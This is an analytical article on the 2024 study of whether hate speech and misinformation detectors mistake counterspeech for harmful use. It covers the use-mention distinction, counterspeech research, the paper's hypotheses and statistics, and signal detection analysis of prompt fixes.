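# Use and mention in content moderation: the 2024 study by Kristina Gligorić, Dan Jurafsky and coauthors

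## What use, mention and counterspeech are

Using words means saying them to express what they mean, while mentioning them means referring to them, or to a claim someone has made with them, without making the claim. Someone who posts "Feminism is a divisive force in society" as an opinion is using those words. Someone answering that post wrote that if you have read only what feminism's detractors write about it, "then you come to believe feminism is a divisive force for society", and urged the reader to try another point of view. This is a mention, because the second writer repeats the claim almost word for word but disagrees with it.

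The pair comes from *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (NLP is natural language processing), by Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024). They found that language models of the time often classified such rebuttals as uses. Detectors of hate speech and misinformation also labelled some of the rebuttals harmful. OpenAI's GPT-4, the best model they tested, did so for roughly one in ten. When they explained the distinction in the prompt and added worked examples, GPT-4 made fewer of these errors but missed slightly more of the posts that were harmful.

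Kristina Gligorić, Myra Cheng, Lucia Zheng, Esin Durmus and Dan Jurafsky wrote the paper while at Stanford University. Jurafsky, a computational linguist, is listed last, the position that customarily goes to the senior researcher. The five posted the paper online in April 2024 and published it that June at the conference of the North American Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics (NAACL) in Mexico City.

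### Use and mention

The authors introduce the distinction with the word "bananas." *Bananas have a peel* uses the word to talk about fruit. *"Bananas" has 7 letters* mentions it, because the sentence is about the word itself. *Dan said "Bananas"* also mentions the word, because the sentence reports what Dan said.

Logicians studied the distinction between use and mention long before online content moderation existed. Alfred Tarski's work on truth in the early 1930s depends on it. In a sentence such as "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white", three words are mentioned on the left and used on the right. Anyone who confuses the two will think the sentence is empty. W. V. O. Quine devoted a section of *Mathematical Logic* (1940) to the distinction. Both men described a quotation as a kind of name, in which the quoted words have no separate meaning. On this view, the name "Cicero"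 is no more a meaningful part of the sentence "'Cicero' has six letters" than the verb "let" is of the word "letters".

Scholars dispute whether Tarski or Quine really held that view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005). The entry also describes a problem with it that is directly relevant to moderation. Donald Davidson pointed out in 1979 that a writer can use and mention the same words at once, as newspapers constantly do. In the sentence *Quine said that quotation "has a certain anomalous feature"*, the quoted words both complete the report of what Quine thought and show his wording. The entry reports that philosophers do not agree on how to draw the line between use and mention beyond simple examples.

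Gligorić and colleagues took their working definition of a mention from a 2010 paper by Shomir Wilson. Wilson counts a word or string of words in a sentence as a mention if it refers to one of its own properties, such as having seven letters. His 2011 dissertation, *A Computational Theory of the Use-Mention Distinction in Natural Language*, moved the emphasis from reference to purpose, so that mentioned words are those "produced to draw attention to linguistic properties that they possess".

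The authors consider only two of the many kinds of mention. One is attributed language, where the writer refers to words as somebody else's, to quote them or to take a stance towards their source. The other is words as themselves, where the writer comments on the choice of a word (an invented example is "'Invasion' is an ugly name for families looking for work"). They leave out proper names and translations, which linguists also study as mention.

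Attributed language stretches Wilson's definition a good deal. Another rebuttal in the paper begins "The charge that Jews are born greedy arises from medieval stereotypes". The charge here is a claim, and the writer could have worded it differently. The authors' instructions to the models accordingly count paraphrase as mention, although a paraphrase need not share any words with the original and so contains no *t* that could refer to itself. In practice, they are studying how people present a claim without asserting it. That broader sense is the useful one for moderation, because a rebuttal does no more harm by paraphrasing a slander than by quoting it.

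### Quotation marks, belief and irony

Quotation marks are an unreliable sign of mention. Speech has none, and people writing informally online often leave them out. Only one of the five rebuttals that the authors print as examples has them. Posts that make the harmful claim can also contain quotation marks. In one misinformation example, the writer quotes people telling them that a vaccine exists, then insists that it is "an experimental gene therapy".

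Human readers can also miss attribution. The authors' examples of *use* include a post reporting that South Africa's Chief Justice Mogoeng called the COVID vaccine "satanic" and a plot to alter DNA. The post's writer goes on to call such ideas "delusions". By Wilson's definition, the post is a mention, and it is hostile to the claims it reports. Two annotators who checked a sample of 160 statements for the authors found no mentions among the uses, but this post suggests that the wider collection contains some.

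Distinguishing use from mention resembles two older tasks in language processing. Factuality concerns whether a text presents an event as having really happened, and committed belief concerns whether the writer is committed to the truth of a proposition. Someone rebutting a claim is not committed to it, but Gligorić and colleagues think detecting belief is not enough to identify mention, because people who use harmful language do not always commit themselves to its truth either. Much of this language is implicit or phrased as a question. For example, someone who asks in earnest "Why do they all come here for the benefits?" (again invented) is using a stereotype without asserting it outright.

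In *Irony and the Use-Mention Distinction* (1981), Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson explained verbal irony as echoic mention, in which the speaker echoes a thought that someone else holds, or might hold, to show what they think of it. On this account, someone who says "Oh yes, feminism has ruined everything" ironically is mentioning the claim about feminism, though nothing in the wording marks it as a mention. To identify the mention, a filter would first have to recognise the speaker's attitude.

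### Counterspeech and whether it works

Counterspeech is a post written to oppose or correct someone else's harmful speech. The term comes from legal theory, where it covers alternatives to censorship, as Caponetto and Cepollaro explain in *The Philosophy of Counter Language*. They quote US Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1927 that the remedy for evil speech is "more speech, not enforced silence". Gligorić and colleagues include replies to misinformation as well as hate.

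The evidence that counterspeech works is mixed, and the effects researchers do find are small. *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (Chung, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 100 papers and found that some interventions reduced hostility and others attracted more of it. The best tests are field experiments on Twitter. *Counterspeech* (Buerger, 2024) summarises one from 2021, in which 1,350 users who had posted xenophobic or racist messages received an appeal to empathy, a joke, a warning of consequences or no reply. Only the appeal to empathy had a significant effect. Users who received it sent an average of 1.3 fewer xenophobic tweets over the next four weeks. *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups* (Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues, 2025) tested related messages on the senders of 2,102 xenophobic tweets. Deletions of these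 tweets rose from 5.1% to 8.7%, but the share of xenophobic posts in the following weeks did not fall significantly.

Buerger notes that most counterspeakers write for the audience, but the evidence on how counterspeech affects audiences is also mixed. Gennaro and colleagues found that xenophobic tweets averaged 0.9 likes after a perspective-taking reply and 2.0 without one, but the difference was not statistically significant after they corrected for testing several outcomes. *Tackling hate speech online* (2025), an experiment with 250 British adults, found no overall effect on what bystanders intended to do. Lasser, Herderich and colleagues (2025), in *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions*, followed more than 130,000 German Twitter discussions over four years and found the least subsequent hate after people simply gave an opinion without insults.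 USC Viterbi's *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Countering Hate Speech on Reddit* (2024) reports that counterspeech was ineffective with newcomers to hate communities that Reddit has since banned.

The case against filtering out counterspeech is that a post opposing hatred is not itself hateful, and removing it hides it from the audience it was written for. This argument doesn't depend on the weakly supported claim that counterspeech reforms hateful people.

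### Why it repeats the words it opposes

To deny a claim, people have to identify it, so rebuttals contain a good deal of harmful language. Caponetto and Cepollaro describe another strategy, which the philosopher Rae Langton named blocking, that can make a rebuttal look worse than the post it answers. In their example, a man sees a woman getting into a large car and remarks that she will surely have her husband park it. A friend replies, "Are you assuming she can't park it because she's a woman?" The man's remark isn't openly sexist, but the friend spells out the sexist assumption so that the man will have to defend it. A filter that reacts to wording would therefore have more to flag in the reply.

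Gligorić and colleagues measured this repetition in 1,826 pairs of a harmful post and its rebuttal. The longest run of text common to both posts averaged 3.44 words. The feminism pair has a run of five. The average is hard to interpret because the study gives no figure for unrelated posts, which would also sometimes share phrases like "in the" or "of the".

Not all counterspeech repeats the speech it answers. Chung and colleagues wrote eight model replies to the statement "Immigrants are invading and stealing our resources", one for each common strategy, and only the reply that accuses the writer of hypocrisy reuses the wording about stealing resources. The others cite public finances, warn of the police, or praise what immigrants bring to the country. The philosopher Maxime Lepoutre recommends this *positive* counterspeech, which affirms an egalitarian view without repeating the slander,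 partly because repeating a bigoted association may strengthen it in people's minds. The empathy messages in the Twitter experiments don't need to repeat the abuse either. The counterspeech with the best experimental support is therefore probably not the kind that filters are most likely to mistake for hate.

### False positives and true positives

The true positive rate and false positive rate describe how well a filter separates hateful posts from counterspeech. Suppose a platform runs a filter on 250 posts, of which 50 are hateful and 200 are replies opposing them. The filter labels 40 of the hateful posts harmful, so its true positive rate is 40 out of 50, or 80%. The 10 it misses are false negatives. It also labels 20 of the replies harmful, so its false positive rate is 20 out of 200, or 10%. If the platform deletes every post labeled harmful, it removes 60 posts, a third of which are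 counterspeech.

Gligorić and colleagues treat the false positive rate on counterspeech as the censorship rate. This is accurate only where a platform acts on the label without human review.

Neither rate is enough to judge a filter on its own. A filter that never labels anything harmful has a false positive rate of zero but is useless. Suppose engineers adjust the filter above to label fewer posts harmful, and it now labels 10 of the replies and 25 of the hateful posts. The false positive rate halves to 5%, but the true positive rate drops from 80% to 50%.

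### Two hard cases

In one of the harmful posts in the paper, the writer complains that children "are being forced fed with this 'Islam' nonsense" at school. The reply reads: "What do you mean by being forced fed? I haven't seen anything like this." Wilson's definition correctly classifies the question as a mention, even without quotation marks or a word of condemnation, because it asks about the meaning of a phrase, which is a property of the phrase. The question is also a clear case of blocking, since Langton's own examples include a hearer who breaks in with "Whadd ya mean". But a sympathiser hoping to hear more could ask the same question, and that would also be a mention. The reply is counterspeech because its second sentence expresses mild doubt. It names no group and contains nothing hateful, so a moderator who saw it without the rest of the thread could not know what it opposes.

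The other case is a report that takes no side, such as "The witness testified that the defendant had called him a ___", with a slur in the blank. This is a mention because the language is attributed, but it doesn't rebut anyone. Gligorić and colleagues name journalism, court documents and personal testimony as places where people have to repeat harmful words, though they study only counterspeech. Their instructions to the models illustrate mention with people who quote hateful language to explain their attitude to it or to offer a counternarrative. A model that learned the distinction only from rebuttals might come to rely on signs of disagreement, which the witness example lacks.

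The report is even harder to classify without quotation marks around the slur, as in "The witness said that a ___ had moved in next door". A reader cannot tell whether the word is the witness's, the reporter's or both. As in Davidson's point, the reporter may be using and mentioning the word at the same time, and in that case a classifier that must choose either "use" or "mention" has no correct answer. Even when the answer is clearly "mention", a platform still has to decide whether to allow the word, as it does with reclaimed slurs and with quotations that people post to hurt others.

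## Whether models confuse mention with use, and whether that censors counterspeech

Gligorić and colleagues argued that hate speech and misinformation detectors censor counterspeech because the models inside them cannot tell mention from use. Their argument has three premises, which they stated as hypotheses and tested one at a time:

1. Models take mention for use when they read counterspeech (H1).
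2. This confusion leads detectors to label counterspeech harmful (H2).
3. What a detector allows people to mention depends on surface features of the text, such as identity terms and the strength of the writer's disagreement (H3).

Their figures show that the models of the time did label some counterspeech harmful. They are much less convincing about the cause.

### The posts and the two tasks

Gligorić, Jurafsky and their coauthors took their material from three existing datasets of harmful posts and replies. Two cover hate speech, and from these they kept only replies by human experts. The third comes from a project on COVID-19 vaccine misinformation and contains both real social media replies and replies written by recruited participants.

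Gligorić, Jurafsky and their coauthors labeled every original post as use and every reply as mention. Two annotators checked 160 of these labels, half of them on replies, by judging whether the writer was using or mentioning the phrase that the post and reply share. They found no errors, but with only 80 replies checked, almost 4% of the remaining replies could still be mislabeled.

The authors report collecting 1,826 pairs, but their percentages suggest that they had half that many. Every error rate for hate speech detection matches a whole number of replies out of 90 (GPT-4's 8.89% is 8 of 90), and every rate for misinformation detection matches a whole number out of 823. Those two totals add up to 913 pairs, or 1,826 single statements. If so, the main results on hate speech are based on 90 replies.

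In the use-mention task, the models had to classify a text as use or mention. The prompt defined both terms and said that the text contained language that "might be considered hateful" (or misinformation). In the detection task, the models had to decide whether a text fitted a definition of hate speech or misinformation, and the prompt did not mention quoting or counterspeech. The prompts included no worked examples, and the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and an "instruct" variant of GPT-3.5 did both tasks. Four older classifiers did only the detection task.

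### H1: models take mention for use

GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20.00% of the replies to hate speech and 23.44% of the replies to misinformation. It mistook use for mention in only 4.44% of the original hateful posts and 3.89% of the original misinformation posts. Its two error rates averaged 12.22% on hate speech and 13.64% on misinformation, compared with 50% for random guessing. GPT-3.5-turbo more often mistook use for mention, in 20.00% of the hateful posts and 49.76% of the misinformation posts. It mistook mention for use in only 6.82% of the replies to hate speech and 8.05% of the replies to misinformation.

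Some of the labels look wrong, such as "use" for the post about Chief Justice Mogoeng, but mistakes like that don't explain GPT-4's errors on replies. If GPT-4 classified the post as a mention, the authors would have counted that as a missed use, and GPT-4 missed few uses.

Mislabelled replies would matter more. A reply such as "My Muslim neighbours are the kindest people on the street" (invented) neither uses nor mentions hateful language, but the prompt allows only those two answers. The annotators found no such reply among their 80, so such replies probably account for only a small part of a 20% error rate.

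Gligorić, Jurafsky and their coauthors did not test human readers under the same conditions as the models, so how well people would do is unclear. The annotators agreed with every label, but they were judging a particular phrase, while the models had to find the relevant words in the whole text.

### H2: the confusion leads to censorship

In the detection task, GPT-4 labelled 8.89% of the replies to hate speech as hateful and 10.21% of the replies to misinformation as misinformation. The older classifiers did worse. Perspective API, a Google toxicity scorer that is going out of service (Chance and Chang 2026, *Policy Over Purpose*), flagged 20.00% of the hate speech replies on its toxicity score and 21.11% on its identity attack score. A HateBERT model trained on the ToxiGen dataset flagged 24.44%, though it missed 77.78% of the posts that were hateful. A fake news classifier barely distinguished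 replies from original posts, labelling 97.93% of the misinformation replies and 94.90% of the original posts as misinformation.

The misinformation figures have another weakness. The authors asked the models whether a text was inaccurate, and a reply can reject a false claim while getting another fact wrong. In one printed example, the reply insists that the Chief Justice was misquoted. If he wasn't, a model could fairly label the reply "misinformation", but the authors counted every reply as harmless.

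To connect the two tasks, Gligorić and her coauthors sorted the replies by whether the model had answered the use-mention question correctly. GPT-4 labelled as harmful 15.78% of the replies for which its use-mention answer was wrong, and 4.54% of those for which it was right. They concluded that errors in the first task "propagate" to the second. But GPT-4 did the tasks in separate prompts, so one answer could not affect the other. The result is a correlation, and a reply that is sarcastic, badly written or full of ugly phrases could cause errors in both tasks.

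Misinformation replies also dominate the comparison. For hate speech alone, GPT-4's error rates were 12.5% and 6.9%, a difference that is not statistically significant (p = 0.37). GPT-3.5-turbo's were 19.35% and 7.02% (p = 0.08). Only the instruct variant showed a clear difference, at 53.12% and 10.34%. GPT-4's rates are based on 90 replies, with errors on 4 of 32 and 4 of 58, and that is far too few replies to detect even a doubling of the error rate.

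The way the authors sorted the replies also looks inconsistent with the models' error rates. GPT-4's combined rates of 15.78% and 4.54% fit 71 of 450 replies and 21 of 463, which would mean it misclassified 450 replies, but its error rates in the use-mention task imply only about 211. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the same arithmetic gives 445 misclassified replies, but its error rates imply about 72. The "wrong" groups are almost the same size for all three models, although their error rates differ widely. Perhaps the authors sorted the replies by something other than each model's own answers. They don't explain the mismatch, so this comparison is weak support for H2.

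Comparing the models with each other gives a different picture. If confusing mention with use were the main cause of censorship, the model that confuses them less should censor less. Between GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, the opposite happened:

| Share of replies | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech replies taken for use | 6.82% | 20.00% |
| Hate speech replies labelled hateful | 11.11% | 8.89% |
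| Misinformation replies taken for use | 8.05% | 23.44% |
| Misinformation replies labelled misinformation | 22.11% | 10.21% |

GPT-4 was better at many other things, such as knowing facts about vaccines, so this doesn't refute H2. It does show that a low error rate on the use-mention task doesn't guarantee a low censorship rate.

A detector can also recognise a mention and still label it hateful. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, ran four Chinese models on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short test cases, and asked for a brief reason with each answer. In the set, 173 cases quote hate speech to challenge it, and one of the models, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, labelled 27 of them hateful. Its reasons included the fact that the speech was quoted. In one, it cited a derogatory phrase as the problem while stating that the sentence only quoted it. Taken at face value, these reasons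 point to a disagreement about what should count as hateful, so teaching the model what a mention is would not settle it. However, Wang and Song warn that a model's stated reasons often differ from the process that produced its answer.

Hostility is another possible cause, and replies by experts probably contain less of it than ordinary ones. Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers*, used Perspective API to score comments in 104 hate forums on Reddit. Counterspeech there scored 88% more toxic than other comments without hate speech. Perspective API may have misread some quoted slurs, but the more toxic replies also drew more toxic answers from hateful users, which suggests that many were openly hostile. A detector that flags someone for insulting a racist may be wrong to call it hate speech, but it has not confused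 mention with use. (The study also found that hateful newcomers who received counterspeech were less likely to keep posting in those forums.)

### H3: surface features drive the errors

Error rates varied widely with the group the original post attacked. GPT-3.5-turbo labelled as hateful 14.15% of the replies to posts attacking Jewish people, compared with 9.09% for people of colour, 6.80% for Muslims and 0.39% for migrants. GPT-4's rates ranged from 12.15% for Jewish people to 0.76% for migrants and 0.00% for disabled people. Gligorić and her coauthors concluded that detectors treat the mere mention of certain identity terms as impermissible.

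GPT-3.5-turbo mislabelled only 0.39% of the replies about migrants, but it also caught only 53.64% of the hateful posts about them, compared with 98.11% of those about Jewish people. It was therefore less likely to label anything about migrants hateful, whether post or reply. This doesn't explain the results for every group, since it caught 96.00% of the hateful posts about disabled people and mislabelled only 4.00% of the replies. These figures cannot come from the 90 replies in the main test, because a rate of 0.39% is only possible with at least 250 replies about migrants alone.

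A bigger problem is that the replies about different groups differ in content. Answering an antisemitic conspiracy theory may mean repeating worse things than answering a complaint about immigration. Wang and Song avoided this by putting seven groups into the same 421 sentence templates. Before they controlled for wording, GLM-5.3-Flash mislabelled 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% for any other group. In identical sentences, its error rate for statements about Black people was only 3.6 percentage points above the average for the other groups. Most of the remaining errors on statements about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. Gaps in missed hate speech were more persistent. Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups. Much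 of the variation in the 2024 false positives may therefore come from the content of the replies about each group.

For misinformation, Gligorić and colleagues looked for words that were significantly more common in either the mislabelled or the correctly labelled replies. "Vaccine", "gene", "therapy", "mRNA" and "DNA" were more common in the replies that GPT-4 mislabelled, while "fake", "news", "lying" and "misleading" were more common in those it labelled correctly. They took this to mean that vaccine terms trigger the error and that strong disagreement prevents it.

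The paper's formulas define the two word lists the opposite way from its text and table, which would make the vaccine replies the correctly labelled ones. The error is probably in the formulas, since the text and table agree and the symbols for the lists are a tick and a cross. Even so, the lists don't fit the explanation neatly, because the words from replies that GPT-4 mislabelled include "wrong", "stop" and "misinformation", which are hardly subtle forms of disagreement. A reply that just shouts "fake news" may also be easy to label because it repeats no false claim, and so contains no mention to confuse with use. The strength of its disagreement would then make little difference.

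The authors also suggest that the vaccine errors come from safety features that stop language models from producing health disinformation. They did not test this, and their limited evidence doesn't favour it. The instruct variant, which they describe as lacking the usual training on human feedback, labelled more of the misinformation replies as misinformation than GPT-3.5-turbo did (26.12% against 22.11%).

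Quotation marks appeared to make GPT-4 more likely to err. It mislabelled 28.57% of the hate speech replies that contained them and 7.23% of those that didn't. For misinformation, the rates were 25.00% and 9.84%. Judging by the percentages, only 7 hate speech replies and 20 misinformation replies contained quotation marks, and GPT-4 mislabelled 2 and 5 of them, respectively. The misinformation result is only just significant (p = 0.027). If GPT-4 had labelled one more of the 20 correctly, the p-value would have been about 0.14.

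### Newer models and paired tests

Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, built a more controlled test in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English written in Roman letters. It has 416 sentences, most of them in 163 minimal pairs, each made up of a misogynistic sentence and a near copy that isn't misogynistic. In 72 of the pairs, both sentences contain the same slur. One pair, in translation, is "She was called ___" and "Calling a woman ___ is wrong". A classifier gets credit for a pair only if it labels both sentences correctly, so one that labels everything misogynistic scores zero.

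On the slur pairs, the best of five simple classifiers labelled 93% of the sentences correctly but only 82% of the pairs. The abstract describes the failures as mislabelled counterspeech, but in the paper's error count the best classifier flagged none of the 72 counterspeech sentences and missed 14 of the 72 abusive ones. On the full set of sentences, however, the strongest classifier labelled about a third of the counterspeech as misogynistic.

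An unnamed frontier language model was credited with getting all 416 items right, though it judged only the 40 sentence frames from which a program generated them. The result is almost worthless as a test because the same model had helped write the sentences. Yadav and Bhardwaj supply code for testing other models but have not run it on any.

The labels are a problem here too. "She was called ___" reports somebody else's words, so it is a mention by the usual definition, but the authors label it misogynistic use. The frontier model marked two frames of this type as borderline because the writer reports a slur without condemning it. The test measures whether a classifier recognises condemnation, so one that flags every neutral report of a slur could still pass.

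Paired scoring would be easy to apply to the 2024 study, where each reply comes with the post it answers. GPT-4 labelled 80.00% of the hateful posts and 91.11% of the replies correctly. If its errors on the two were unrelated, multiplying these rates gives the share of pairs in which it got both right, about 73%. Wang and Song found that such multiplication predicts paired scores to within 0.008 on HateCheck and a set of film reviews. Pairs help keep the wording constant, but a paired score adds little once a study has reported both error rates.

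The four models Wang and Song tested in September 2026 are the most recent in these studies. All scored above 0.95 overall on HateCheck (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless cases), but MiniMax had a 15.6% error rate on quoted counterspeech. That is worse than GPT-4's 8.89% two years earlier, though the two models were tested on different sentences. Wang and Song did not test the leading American models of late 2026.

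Good results on short, tidy test sentences don't carry over to real posts. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how well detectors ranked hateful posts above other posts. The average score was 87.2% on the test sentences in HateCheck but 9.4% on a representative sample of tweets. Mention was part of the difficulty, as many of the inoffensive tweets that the detectors ranked as most hateful mentioned hate speech. In one, the user asked whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians "subhumans".

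*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) examined the 0.5% of tweets that the best older classifiers scored as most hateful. The largest group of false positives, on average 38% of the tweets examined, were merely offensive, with swearing or insults that targeted no protected group. Most of the other false positives quoted or mentioned hate, or depended on context or spelling. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the only recent model in the study, caught most of the hateful tweets only by flagging a great many harmless ones. The error analysis doesn't cover GPT-5.1, so it is not known how many of those were mentions.

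## Whether a prompt can teach the distinction

Gligorić and colleagues' fourth hypothesis (H4) was that detectors would make fewer errors if their prompts explained the use-mention distinction and how to treat mentioned language. To test it, they added this explanation to the detection prompt without changing the models. The addition worked better for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5-turbo, which missed far more misinformation as a result.

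### Three versions of the fix

The original detection prompt defined hateful content and asked for a label. The authors extended it in three ways.

The examples-only version adds five short texts with their correct labels but no explanation of use or mention. Three are hateful: one calls gay people a burden, one says the writer feels unsafe around Arabs, and one tells queer people to keep out. The other two are rebuttals that repeat the first two claims and condemn them.

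The instruction-only version has no examples. It tells the model that a text is hateful when it actively uses hateful language, not when it refers to such language, and that people who quote or paraphrase hate speech to provide a counternarrative are not being hateful.

The full version contains the instruction, the examples, and definitions of use and mention. It also uses chain of thought, in which the model writes out some reasoning before it answers, so each example now includes a line of reasoning to imitate. For the hateful texts, the reasoning is that hateful language is actively used to express hate. For the rebuttals, it is that hateful language is mentioned and that the purpose is a counternarrative.

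GPT-4 receives the definitions, the rule and the five examples, followed by a reply such as "The charge that Jews are born greedy arises from medieval stereotypes" and a cue to think step by step. If it follows the pattern, it writes that the reply mentions hateful language, then that the reply does so to provide a counternarrative, and finally "not hateful". The authors take the label from the end of this answer.

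The prompt teaches a narrower rule than the use-mention distinction. Its rule is that a text mentioning hateful arguments "is not hateful when debunking", so it is unclear whether a neutral court report would count as hateful. Both example rebuttals also condemn the claim outright, so a model could learn to detect condemnation. A mild reply such as "What do you mean by being forced fed?" has little in common with either example.

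### What the fix did for GPT-4

| GPT-4's prompt | Hate speech: false positives | Hate speech: true positives | Misinformation: false positives | Misinformation: true positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 8.89% | 80.00% | 10.21% | 91.98% |
| Examples only | 5.02% | 79.81% | 5.28% | 86.09% |
| Instruction only | 5.41% | 79.81% | 7.33% | 89.57% |
| Full version | 1.55% | 77.61% | 4.18% | 89.57% |

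Gligorić and coauthors report that the full version cut false positives by 82.61% for hate speech and 59.06% for misinformation in relative terms, or by 7.34 and 6.03 percentage points. True positives also fell by 2.99% and 2.62%, or about 2.4 points in each case, which they describe as marginal.

The table probably has one wrong digit. The authors say the examples and the instruction each reduced true positives on hate speech by 1.49%, but a fall from 80.00% to 79.81% is only 0.24%. A 1.49% fall would give 78.81%. Their printed formula for relative change is also wrong, because it divides by the new rate instead of the old one, which would make the 82.61% reduction 474%.

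The sample is even less clear. The three reductions in hate speech false positives (43.48%, 39.13% and 82.61%) equal 10/23, 9/23 and 19/23, which fits a baseline of 23 errors. But GPT-4 seems to have made only 8 errors on 90 replies in the main test, so Gligorić and her coauthors probably compared the prompts on a larger set of replies. They still give the main test's 8.89% as the baseline, and the new rates are that figure lowered by the stated reductions. If GPT-4's error rate on the larger set was different, 1.55% is wrong too.

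The drop from 23 errors to 4 is too large to be due to chance. The loss of true positives is much less certain, since a 2.99% reduction is consistent with losing 2 posts out of 67.

### What it saves and what it lets through

Suppose a platform receives 500 hateful posts and 500 rebuttals, and GPT-4 labels all of them. The full version of the fix saves about 37 rebuttals (7.34% of 500) and lets about 12 more hateful posts through (2.39% of 500). The fix does more good than harm if a wrongly removed rebuttal is as bad as a missed hateful post.

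The trade-off gets worse as hateful posts become more common relative to rebuttals. At 3.07 hateful posts per rebuttal (7.34 divided by 2.39), the fix lets through one hateful post for every rebuttal it saves, and above that ratio it lets through more. For misinformation, the break-even point is 2.5 posts per rebuttal. If a platform considers letting through one of these posts twice as bad as losing a rebuttal, both break-even points are half as high.

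The break-even point for hate speech is only a rough estimate, because it depends on those 2 posts out of 67. The break-even point would be about six hateful posts per rebuttal if GPT-4 had lost one post, and about two if GPT-4 had lost three.

Most posts on a platform are neither hateful nor rebuttals, and Gligorić, Jurafsky and their coauthors did not test the fix on such posts. The reasoning in the examples describes every text as either using or mentioning hateful language, so the model has no pattern to follow for a post that does neither, such as one about football.

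### Whether GPT-4 learned anything

The fix could have worked simply by raising GPT-4's threshold for labeling any post harmful, without making it better at telling rebuttals from hateful posts.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, offers a way to check. It treats a filter as giving each post a score for how harmful it looks and labelling the post harmful if the score passes a threshold. The scores of hateful posts and of rebuttals form two overlapping bell curves. The distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations, is called d-prime:

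d′ = z(true positive rate) − z(false positive rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Moving the threshold changes both rates but not d-prime, which rises only if the filter gets better at separating the two kinds of post.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, show why accuracy alone can't settle whether a prompt teaches the distinction. They studied how well language models judge when to call an external tool. Two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had almost the same accuracy, but one rarely called the tool and the other called it most of the time. The models were about equally good at recognising when a call was needed, and differed mainly in their thresholds for making one.

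Gligorić and colleagues do not report d-prime, but it can be calculated from their rates. GPT-4's d-prime on hate speech is 0.84 − (−1.35), or 2.19, without the fix and 0.76 − (−2.16), or 2.92, with the full version. The table below gives d-prime for both models and every version of the prompt, using 78.81% in place of the apparent misprint. For GPT-3.5-turbo they give only relative changes, so its values also rely on the baseline rates from the main test.

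| d-prime | No fix | Examples only | Instruction only | Full version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, hate speech | 2.19 | 2.44 | 2.41 | 2.92 |
| GPT-4, misinformation | 2.67 | 2.70 | 2.71 | 2.99 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, hate speech | 1.99 | 2.21 | 2.13 | 2.63 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, misinformation | 1.86 | 2.15 | 2.05 | 1.88 |

On hate speech, GPT-4 got better at telling rebuttals from hateful posts. Moving the threshold alone to cut its false positive rate to 1.55% would have lowered its true positive rate to about 51%, but the actual rate was 77.61%. The threshold also moved, which is why GPT-4 missed slightly more hateful posts.

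The gain on misinformation was smaller and appeared only with the full version of the prompt. On their own, the examples and the instruction each barely changed d-prime, so they mainly shifted the threshold. The examples, for instance, halved GPT-4's false positives but also lowered its true positive rate by nearly 6 percentage points.

With the full version of the prompt, GPT-3.5-turbo's results on misinformation look like a pure threshold shift. Its false positives fell by 73.04%, from 22.11% to about 6%, but its true positives also fell by 27.24%, from 86.15% to about 63%. With 500 misinformation posts and 500 rebuttals, the model would wrongly flag about 81 fewer rebuttals but miss about 117 more misinformation posts. Gligorić and coauthors report "similar patterns" with this model, which is fair for hate speech but not for misinformation, where either simpler version would have been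 a better choice.

We should expect a change of prompt to shift the threshold. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that attempts to bias language models towards one answer mainly moved the threshold, and describes the threshold as a property of the model and the prompt together. It therefore compares models only on identical prompts. It also reports that d-prime changed somewhat, so a small rise like GPT-4's 0.03 with examples alone is little evidence that the examples taught it the distinction.

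The d-prime formula assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested three models on factual questions and found that, for all three, the scores for correct answers were more spread out than those for wrong ones. If the scores for harmful posts are also more spread out than those for harmless ones, moving the threshold to reduce false positives loses fewer true positives than the formula implies, and some of GPT-4's apparent learning could be an illusion.

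GPT-4 still shows gains after this correction, though the gain on misinformation is slight. Even with the most extreme asymmetry Cacioli found, a threshold shift alone would have left GPT-4 with true positive rates of about 66% on hate speech and 88% on misinformation, both lower than the rates it achieved. GPT-3.5-turbo looks worse after the correction. A threshold shift alone would have left it catching about 75% of the misinformation, but it caught only 63% with the full prompt, so the prompt seems to have made it worse at telling misinformation from rebuttals. The correction is only a rough check, because the models Cacioli tested are much smaller than GPT-4 and did a different task.

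### What the full version taught

Gligorić and coauthors did not test chain of thought without the use-mention material. GPT-4 had to answer the original prompt immediately, so any prompt that let it reason first might have reduced its mistakes. On hate speech, the examples and the instruction raised d-prime without written reasoning, so the use-mention material probably accounts for part of the gain. On misinformation, neither helped GPT-4 much alone, so the reasoning may account for most of the gain.

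They also didn't repeat the use-mention task with the fix in place, which would have been the most direct test of H4. In that task, GPT-4 had mistaken 20.00% of the hate speech replies for uses. With the full prompt, it has to answer much the same question in its first line of reasoning, yet it labelled only 1.55% of replies hateful. Either the prompt made it much better at recognising mention, or it often reached the right label in another way, such as by noticing condemnation. Its written reasoning might help to distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't analyse it.

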